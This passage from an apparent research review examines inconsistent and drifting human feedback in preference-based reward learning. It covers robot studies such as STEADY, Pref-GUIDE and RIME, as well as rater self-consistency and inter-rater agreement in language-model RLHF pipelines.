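| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
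| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the disputed pairs gave the worst results on every task, so disagreement does harm learning. But training on the pairs with the highest agreement beat training on a random selection only for running, where the difference was within one standard deviation, and was much worse for walking.

One likely reason is that a reward model learns little from pairs that are easy to judge. People agree when one figure is upright and the other is on the floor. A reward model can learn from a hundred such pairs that falling is bad, but not how to tell which of two upright figures is walking better.

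Ties may also matter. If 50 people compare two equally good clips and can press "equal", their answers give fairly reliable evidence that the two rewards are close. Keeping only the pairs that raters agree on can discard this evidence, because people often split between "equal" and a slight preference.

Simulations by Lee and colleagues support both explanations. On a four-legged robot, a synthetic rater that answered "equal" on close pairs gave better results than one that always picked the winner. Programs that asked about the pairs they were least able to predict got more "equal" answers than other programs, but their robots still performed better.

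Luck may account for part of the result. Each set held 100 of only 173 usable pairs, so the highest and lowest sets shared 27 pairs, and a random set would share about 58 with the highest. The random score also averages over different selections, while each of the other scores depends on a single set. Still, the highest and lowest sets together contain every usable pair, so when random selections beat both, as they did for standing and walking, the mix of clear and close pairs is a plausible cause.

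### Putting one rater's scores on a better scale

Yu and colleagues tried to repair scalar ratings instead of discarding them. Their method, STEADY, assumes that each person uses one range of numbers for behaviour she likes and another for behaviour she doesn't, and that these ranges differ between people.

STEADY sorts a rater's scores into a positive and a negative group. Each of the first 20 scores goes in the positive group if it is above average and in the negative group otherwise. STEADY then tries each later score in both groups and keeps the choice that leaves the groups further apart. If a score could plausibly belong to either group, STEADY also moves the lowest positive score into the negative group and the highest negative score into the positive group, to reduce the overlap.

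Each score then gets a weight, which is above 1 if the score is farther from the other group than its own group's average is, and at most 1 otherwise. The robot learns from the label (plus or minus) multiplied by this weight.

Suppose a rater gives bad moves 5 or 6 and good moves 8 or 9. A rule that counts everything above 5 as praise would reward the bad moves she scored 6. STEADY would treat a 6 as criticism and a 9 as strong praise.

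Yu and colleagues trained 225 programs, each on one person's ratings of the button-pressing arm, and ran each program ten times on the real robot. They scored the runs with the task's own reward rule, under which totals could range from −50 (worst) to 14 (best).

| Alternative | STEADY's average lead |
|---|---|
| Binary ratings | 4.22 |
| Scalar ratings with 5 subtracted | 5.12 |
| Scalar ratings, above 5 counted as good | 4.99 |
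| Scalar ratings, above the average of the last 20 counted as good | 6.07 |

All four leads were statistically significant. The last three comparisons used the same people's scores, so those gains must come from how the program processed the scores. The binary ratings came from a different group of 45 people, which makes that comparison slightly less reliable.

When people scored on an 11-point scale, they repeated their exact score only a quarter of the time. Those scores still produced the best robots and were more useful than a plain "good" or "bad".

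STEADY probably doesn't work by correcting drift, though. It keeps old scores in its groups, so it would adapt slowly if a rater became more generous. The method that compared each score with the last 20 would adapt faster, but it did worst. A likely reason is that the recent average also falls when the robot performs badly, so mediocre moves in a failed attempt count as good.

### Comparing only moments that are close in time

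Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, also used short stretches of recent ratings, but differently. They reused data from an earlier experiment, GUIDE, in which 50 people watched a program learn three simple games and rated its play continuously from −1 to 1. These people rated a bowling game for five minutes, and a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek for ten minutes each. The program then trained for another 15 to 50 minutes using a reward model fitted to the ratings.

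Ji and Chen suspected that people first reward a program for exploring and later expect it to reach the goal. They plotted the clips so that similar ones were close together and found that neighbouring clips often had very different ratings. This fits their explanation, but the plot doesn't show when people gave each rating, so random error could produce the same pattern.

The method assumes that a rater's standard stays roughly constant for five seconds, long enough for ten ratings. It compares every pair of ratings within that window and treats the higher-rated moment as the preferred one. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, it records a tie. It then moves the window forward by one rating and repeats the comparisons. A rater who has become stricter since the start of the session does no harm, because the program never directly compares her early ratings with her late ones.

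Ten minutes of feedback contains about 1,200 ratings, which produce about 10,800 different pairs. One careless rating can affect up to 18 of these pairs, so they are not independent judgements.

A second version of the method pools raters. It fits a separate reward model to each person's comparisons, then has all 50 models vote on each pair. If 35 score A higher and 15 score B higher, the final reward model learns from a label of 0.7 in favour of A.

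Among the 15 people with the best scores on cognitive tests, the individual version beat GUIDE's original method in all three games. Across all 50 people, it did slightly worse than the original in the treasure hunt. The voting version did best in both groups. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, it also beat a program trained with detailed, expert-written rewards.

Ji and Chen also removed parts of the method to see what mattered. Performance dropped without the five-second window, without the allowance for ties, and when they replaced the vote shares with a simple majority. Fitting one reward model to everyone's data worked well in bowling but not in the two harder games.

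The voting more likely works by averaging out errors spread across all the raters than by giving better raters more influence. The 15 people with the highest test scores made up 30% of the group, and their models accounted for 30% to 31% of the winning votes.

The experiment did not measure how consistent each rater was with themselves or how well a physical robot performed. The games also had fixed goals, so seeking a consensus among raters made more sense than it would among exoskeleton wearers, whose preferences differ.

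### Raters who make errors on purpose

Most research on inconsistent feedback uses synthetic raters, because a researcher can set their error rate exactly. Lee and colleagues defined the standard types in 2021:

| Synthetic rater | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Random on close calls | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Finds the right answer, then reverses it 10% of the time |
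| Equal | Declares a tie when the totals are close |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer when both clips earn too little |
| Short-sighted | Counts each step 10% less than the step after it |

The short-sighted rater gives almost no weight to the beginning of a long clip. In a 50-step clip, the first step counts only 0.6% as much as the last. People who gave the tea-making robot's final step a high score made a similar error.

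The two training methods that Lee and colleagues tested worked well when the rater declared ties or skipped questions, but often did badly when the rater made mistakes or chose randomly on close calls.

Researchers still use these types. *RIME* (2024), which became the usual baseline for methods that filter out errors, adopts the same definitions. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to binary ratings and combines several in the same test.

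### How many random errors can newer methods tolerate?

Several recent methods cope when far more than 10% of answers are reversed. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models side by side. Each model selects the 60% of comparisons that best fit its predictions, and the next model trains on them. Because the models start out different, one model's mistakes are less likely to reinforce themselves.

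The simulated arm was also given one to three expert demonstrations per task. With 40% of answers reversed, it succeeded about 80% of the time at tasks such as opening a drawer and hammering a nail. Other methods given the same number of demonstrations had success rates roughly 40 to 70 percentage points lower, so the demonstrations alone don't explain the result.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) describes a program that learns what the preferred clips have in common, instead of relying on individual comparisons, and rewards behaviour that resembles them. A few wrongly preferred clips have little influence on the overall pattern.

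On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, a new method scored 85 with no added errors, 83 with 20% of answers reversed and 66 with 40% reversed. A standard method based on the Bradley-Terry model scored 74, 50 and 59 at the same error rates. The standard method scored higher at 40% than at 20%, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. Across six tasks and four error rates, the new method beat the standard one in 16 of 24 cases.

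Rajaram and colleagues added errors by reversing answers that people had given. Those answers already contained some errors, so the true error rate was unknown in every condition, including the one with "no added errors."

Tolerance also depends on the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tests a method that learns safety limits from comparisons, and measures how far the learned costs are from the true ones. In robot navigation with all answers correct, the distance was 17 for the new method and 43 for a standard Bradley-Terry method. With 30% of answers reversed, the distances were 83 and 80, respectively, so the new method lost its advantage.

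The button-pressing raters' self-consistency implies that 14% to 24% of their answers were unusual for them, which is close to the 20% that the method from Rajaram and colleagues tolerated well. The comparison is reassuring only if people's errors resemble random reversals.

### Why random reversals are a poor stand-in for people

Suppose a robot arm carries cans, and in 25 of 100 pairs of clips, the faster clip shows it bumping the table. A rater who never notices bumps picks the faster clip in all 25 and answers the other 75 correctly. A synthetic rater that reverses 25% of answers at random has the same error rate, but still picks the clip without the bump in about three-quarters of those 25 pairs. A reward model can learn from the synthetic rater's answers that bumps are bad, although it will underestimate how bad.

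The robot learns from the human rater that bumping is fine as long as the arm is fast, and more answers only strengthen that conclusion. It then seeks out fast movements that involve bumping because they earn the most predicted reward.

Drift causes a different problem. Suppose a rater prefers cautious movements in her first 300 comparisons and fast ones in her last 100, because the robot has become more skilful. A filter such as RIME flags answers that contradict the current reward model and reverses those that contradict it most strongly. It could therefore reverse her latest 100 answers to match a preference she no longer holds. The method by Hosseini and colleagues doesn't solve this, because it assigns each rater a single trust value for all her answers.

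*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested what happens when a rater's errors depend on the clips. In some conditions, the synthetic rater confused clips that looked alike. In others, it made errors on the pairs that the reward model could predict least well.

Errors are hard to filter out when the reward model gives both clips similar chances of being preferred. The filter measures the surprise of each answer, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives clip A a 95% chance and the rater picks B, the surprise is 3.0, which is easy to spot. If the model gives A a 52% chance, the surprise is 0.73 for picking B and 0.65 for picking A, so the filter can hardly distinguish a wrong answer from a right one.

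The table shows the final scores of two simulated robots trained with RIME, averaged over five runs. Higher is better.

| Where the errors fall | Running robot, 10% errors | Running robot, 40% errors | Walking robot, 10% errors | Walking robot, 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 652 | 309 | 848 | 120 |
| On similar clips | 585 | 270 | 777 | 360 |
| On pairs the model can't predict | 550 | 2 | 918 | 113 |
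| Both combined | 562 | 0 | 762 | 170 |

At a 40% error rate, the running robot still learned something when the errors were random, but almost nothing when they fell on unpredictable pairs. The walking robot did three times better with errors on similar clips than with random errors. Mixing up two similar clips often does little damage because their rewards are usually close.

Structured errors at a 10% rate did more harm than random reversals in 20 of 24 cases, which covered three robots and eight kinds of structured error, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. RIME's filtering often didn't help. On the running task, it was not the best method in 94% of the settings, even though the other methods had no filter.

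An error rate alone can therefore be misleading. Li and colleagues also used image-interpreting AI models as raters for a game of balancing a pole on a cart. The smallest model chose wrongly 45.8% of the time, mostly between nearly identical images, and the program it trained scored −201. A program trained with random errors at the same rate scored much lower, at −2,237.

Human answers can contradict a task's reward function more often than random answers would. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, compared people's judgements of a simulated hand handling a pen with the task's reward function. In two data sets, 60% and 55% of the answers contradicted it. Yang and colleagues call these contradictions noise and blame them for their method's limited success on those tasks. In their simulations with a four-legged robot, every method they tested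 did worse as the share of randomly reversed answers approached 50%.

But a person guessing on every pair would contradict the formula only about half the time. The 60% figure could be partly luck. Data sets of this kind can contain as few as 100 pairs, and guessing would produce at least 60 contradictions in 100 pairs about 3% of the time. If it isn't luck, the raters were probably judging something the formula doesn't reward, such as how natural the movement looked. A robot that learned their preferences perfectly would then score poorly on the formula, even if it did what the raters wanted.

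## Do large feedback pipelines show the same inconsistency, and do they check for it?

In the few repeat tests of language-model preferences, people contradicted themselves at least as often as people who compared robot videos. It is hard to say whether the large pipelines do better, because their developers publish very little about how consistent each rater is, though some report how often different raters agree.

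### From many raters to one reward model

In a typical pipeline, a language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the best one. The developer fits a single reward model to all the raters' choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, and trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues thought products such as ChatGPT had probably used many more raters than a robotics study, but the numbers weren't public.

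Developers can screen raters before hiring them. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI wanted raters to stand in for its own researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the researchers also compared candidates' judgements with their own and used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off.

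A rater can pass such a test and still answer differently when shown the same item again. One who matches the researchers on 75% of two-way choices could repeat 63% of her answers if she is equally likely to err on every item, or 100% if she always makes the same errors.

The number of people who judge each item varies between preference data sets. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the writing data set WQ-LMArena relies on one person's judgement, HREF and HelpSteer3 take a majority vote, and LitBench counts upvotes. Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that one judgement per pair is enough only if another rater, or the same rater in another setting, would have given an interchangeable answer.

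### What part do human ratings play in 2026?

Human choices are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others. In mathematics and coding, a program can check an answer, for example against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, an AI grader can score an answer using a rubric, a list of explicit criteria.

The laboratories' documents show that they still use human ratings. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that workers from outside platforms help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card's section on these workers covers pay and working conditions, but not how many there are or how consistently they answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning data, and Google (2026)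 repeats that description in a later summary of its training data. None of these statements gives the share of training that depends on human ratings.

For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA trained an AI grader to predict which of two answers people had preferred and how helpful they had found each one. It trained the grader on HelpSteer3, on part of a public collection of about 140,000 human comparisons, and on some synthetic safety examples. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA first trained the model with automatically checked rewards, then used a grader trained with HelpSteer3's method. This grader compared every pair of answers to each prompt, so 16 answers would give 120 comparisons without any new human judgement.

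A developer can therefore collect relatively few human judgements and still depend on them heavily, because a grader trained to match people's judgements will also learn the errors they share.

Graders that skip this training have other problems. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. An AI grader given no examples of people's choices correctly predicted which answer they chose 59.6% of the time. The AI graders also chose the personalised answer much more often than the people did.

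### Agreement between raters

The early figures all measure agreement. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites 73% to 77% for comparing summaries in a 2020 study and 63% for judging helpful and harmless answers in a 2022 study. If the two options win equally often, these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.5 and 0.26. Wu describes the 63% as agreement between raters and researchers, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. When Wu had 50 new people judge pairs from the 2022 data, they matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

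Newer agreement figures can look much better because raters are answering a different question. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) had people and AI models classify harmful conversations using written definitions. For harassment, three human raters disagreed on about 4.3% of conversations, and three AI models on about 3.8%. But if most of the conversations contained no harassment, unanimous agreement would usually be easy. The test also used only 392 conversations, so the gap between people and AI models is about two conversations.

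### How often do people repeat their own preferences?

Direct tests of rater self-consistency are rare. They require the same person to judge the same answer more than once, which Ghafouri and colleagues explain seldom happens in most widely used preference data sets.

The clearest recent test is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where ten people chose the same side on 68% of 75 comparisons when asked again after three days. This measure is a little strict because people could also answer "about the same". Someone who preferred A the first time and called it a tie the second would count as inconsistent without having reversed their choice. The sample is also small. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 79%.

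In response, the researchers kept only the comparisons in which someone had called one answer "much better", which left 291 of 673 clear choices. Their reward model predicted people's choices on these with 72.8% accuracy.

In the repeat test, people repeated 74% of their "much better" choices. By the calculation used for the button-pressing raters' error rate, a program that knew everyone's usual answer would predict a single choice correctly between 74% and 85% of the time. The reward model's accuracy may therefore have been close to the best possible. Without the repeat test, a reader would probably have attributed all its errors to the model.

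In the *Video2World* benchmark, which used AI-built simulations, raters made the same choice in 8 of 12 repeats. This is about the same rate, but 12 repeats add little evidence.

People can rate much more consistently when they aren't asked for a preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. Each saw three pairs again, with the two answers in swapped order and at least 12 other items in between. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Ratings picked uniformly at random would be that close only 52% of the time, so the raters weren't guessing. But judging similarity didn't require them to decide, for example, whether a short answer is better than a thorough one.

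Ghafouri and colleagues searched for repeats in PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored chatbots' answers out of 100. They found 44 cases where one person gave identical text scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. These cases show that large contradictions happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

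They classified 25 of the 44 contradictions as "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real preference. Another 14 reflected preferences that people had made up on the spot, four came from problems such as careless reading, and one reflected a real but unsettled opinion. The researchers report that every contradiction about generic content was a non-attitude. This is largely true by definition, because they used the content to decide which contradictions were non-attitudes.

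### Why can an average be reliable when single ratings aren't?

Broukhim and colleagues measured how many raters it takes to get a reliable score. They chose 100 conversations from PRISM, each with two chatbot replies. Some people read the replies and others heard a computer voice speak them. Each person judged 20 conversations, using a slider from 1 to 100 that didn't show the number. After attention checks, 94 people remained, and each reply had about nine ratings in each format.

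The researchers measured rater consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. For a single rating, it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, both of which they class as poor. For the average of about nine ratings, it was 0.74 for text, which they call near good, and 0.81 for audio, which they call good.

Suppose the variance of the text ratings is 100 units. About 24 units come from differences between replies, and the other 76 come from the raters. Averaging nine independent ratings leaves the 24 units unchanged but divides the 76 by nine, leaving 8.4. The reliability of the average is then 24 / (24 + 8.4), or 0.74. In general, if r is the reliability of one rating, the average of k ratings has

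reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Raters per reply | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

None of the raters became more reliable as the group grew. The same arithmetic may explain the very high reliability reported in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers. The researchers repeatedly split their human judgements into random halves and estimated people's overall preferences from each half. Reliability was 0.975 when the advertising carried a label and 0.966 when it didn't. According to the formula, averages of about 100 ratings would reach that level even if each rating were as unreliable as a single text rating in the study by Broukhim and colleagues.

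These figures don't measure self-consistency, because nobody rated the same reply twice. The 76 units of variance from the raters could come from people changing their minds, using the slider differently or having different tastes. A single rating could have a reliability of 0.24 even if every rater would repeat every rating perfectly.

A reliable average can also depend on whether people read or heard the reply. Broukhim and colleagues found that readers and listeners gave the higher average score to the same reply in 53 of 100 conversations, close to the 50 expected by chance. In some conversations, they probably differed because listening and reading are different experiences. For example, people tended to score longer replies higher, but the effect was weaker in audio.

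Random error probably explains part of it too. The reliability figures cover all 200 replies, so they can be high just because people agree that the replies in one conversation are better than those in another. A reward model has to learn which of two replies to the same prompt is better, and the average of nine raters' scores could be less reliable for that comparison.

### What happens when researchers remove inconsistent raters?

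Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether raters' answers express real preferences before deciding how to combine them. Combining answers works when raters understand the question the same way, already have stable views and can express them through the available buttons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons meet these conditions, especially when one response is clearly better. They are more worried about questions of value, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

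Researchers tested rater consistency with PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. It contains no exact repeats, so they looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. On these, 29% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to one request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

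This tests whether ratings change with wording, which is a stricter test than asking the same question twice. A rater might give a prompt the same score every time but a different score when it includes a technical phrase. The researchers also report that 36% of paired ratings were inconsistent, but this broader figure is harder to interpret because it includes four pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful than the other.

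The less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If all inconsistency were random error around a shared opinion, removing them shouldn't have shifted the ratings in a particular direction.

According to the paper's summary, filtering shifted average ratings by more than 13 points, but in the analysis, 13.2 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would shift the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

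The 18.6% figure also needs a comparison with random removal, because removing any group of raters can change some close votes. If ten raters split six to four and a researcher keeps five at random, the majority reverses 26% of the time. The main text doesn't report how many verdicts would change if the same number of raters were removed at random.

Strict raters could also appear more consistent because their scores sit near the end of the scale. A rater who gives nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can't contradict herself by 15 points, while one who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Filtering would then favour strict raters even if their judgement was no better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering improves the reward model.

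Even with these doubts, the result matters for large pipelines because it shows that a rule for removing unreliable raters can also change which opinions win. Screening raters by background wouldn't avoid the problem, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

### Which findings from robotics carry over?

Raters in large pipelines are almost certainly inconsistent on near-ties too, because similar things are hard to compare, whatever they are. Broukhim and colleagues also had an AI model score the replies. One person's rating picked the same winner as the whole group on 76% to 78% of prompts where the model's scores for the two replies were furthest apart, but on only 49% to 52% where they were closest. The lower repeat rate for slight preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also supports this.

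Raters also miss details in text, just as they missed a can hitting a table. One of Wu's participants praised an answer as "specific and accurate" even though it called Lucifer a planet. The harm raters in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* made similar errors. They flagged death threats that had no identifiable target without working through the definition, and often assigned only one category to a conversation that belonged in several.

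Raters' standards probably also shift in large pipelines, though there is less direct evidence of this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift as a common source of error and recommends calibration tasks and regular audits. Developers of large pipelines also revise their definitions of harm while raters are still working, a cause of drift that the small robot studies mostly lacked. Retraining every group after each revision is expensive, so some raters may continue to apply an old rule.

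Broukhim and colleagues found that average ratings stayed level over the 20 conversations, even though people worked faster as they went on. They conclude that sessions of up to an hour are practical. But each person's standard may still have changed, because the average would also stay level if half the raters became five points stricter and the other half five points more generous. In the button-pressing experiment, people shifted in both directions, which the researchers could see only because they tracked each person separately.

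The strongest finding from exoskeleton studies is that people come to prefer more help as they learn to walk with the device. This probably has no close equivalent in rating text. People learn while rating chatbots, and may become better at spotting false claims, but their bodies don't have to adapt before they can judge an answer.

Memory for motion is another doubtful case. An exoskeleton wearer has to remember how the last setting felt, while a reader can usually look at both answers again. Speech falls in between. Listeners in the study by Broukhim and colleagues replayed the first reply after hearing the second in 23% of trials. Readers and listeners both received the replies one after the other, and both tended to score the second one higher. Text has the opposite problem in repeat tests, because it is easy to remember.

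The 76.3% self-consistency of the button-pressing raters is not a reliable estimate for a language-model pipeline. Those raters judged single robot movements in three-second clips, while readers in the study by Broukhim and colleagues spent an average of 79 seconds on each conversation. A long answer gives a rater more evidence, but also more chances to change what she pays attention to.

### Does scale make inconsistency harmless?

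Collecting many judgements can probably compensate for inconsistent raters if their errors are independent. Suppose raters pick the better answer 65% of the time for some type of comparison. The standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 judgements and half a point with 10,000, which is more than precise enough to identify the better type of answer. A reward model can learn from many similar pairs, so collecting one judgement per pair can be a sensible use of a budget.

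Wu's experiments with reward models partly support this view. He trained two models of different sizes on the 2022 data with a random share of the labels reversed. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between its scores for good and bad answers halved when about 16% of labels were reversed, and the larger model's gap halved at about 33%. A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful, since a model that halves every difference still ranks the answers in the same order.

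But collecting more ratings can't correct a bias that raters share, and neither can voting. If raters are drawn to long answers and pick a better, shorter one only 45% of the time, 10,000 judgements will make the developer very confident that the longer answers are better. Broukhim and colleagues found that people gave higher scores to longer replies in both formats, which suggests that such a bias is plausible. NVIDIA adjusts rewards for length and gives a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality. Corrections like this can work for biases that developers already know about, but more ratings won't reveal the others.

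Where the errors fall also matters. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on which the answers were closest, the reward models learned almost nothing. Reversing the 30% with the widest gaps did much less damage. Reversing all the closest labels is a harsher test than ordinary indecision, because a person who guesses on a near-tie picks the worse answer only about half the time. It better represents a group of raters who all settle close calls by the same irrelevant feature, such as length.

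Such damage can be hard to detect from inside a pipeline. In another test, Wu used reward models trained on corrupted labels to choose the best of up to 64 answers, then scored their choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, yet the corrupted model scored its choices higher the more answers it had to choose from. Half-reversed labels contain no information, so the test doesn't show how much damage real raters do. It does show that developers can't rely on a reward model's own scores to reveal bad training labels.

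Wu's best-known result is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it first appears. Right after some choices, Wu showed his 50 participants the answer they had rejected, told them they had picked it, and asked them to explain why. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. This is a good reason to distrust the explanations that raters write. But each swap came after the participant had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants would have chosen differently if asked again.

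Adding more raters helps least when an assistant has to suit one person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people judged answers to their own questions, based on their own memories, and some wanted the personal details left out. Ratings from thousands of other people could help a reward model learn what people usually like, but not whether a particular user wants the assistant to bring up her job. The developer depends on that user's answers to learn this, as an exoskeleton's designer depends on the wearer's.
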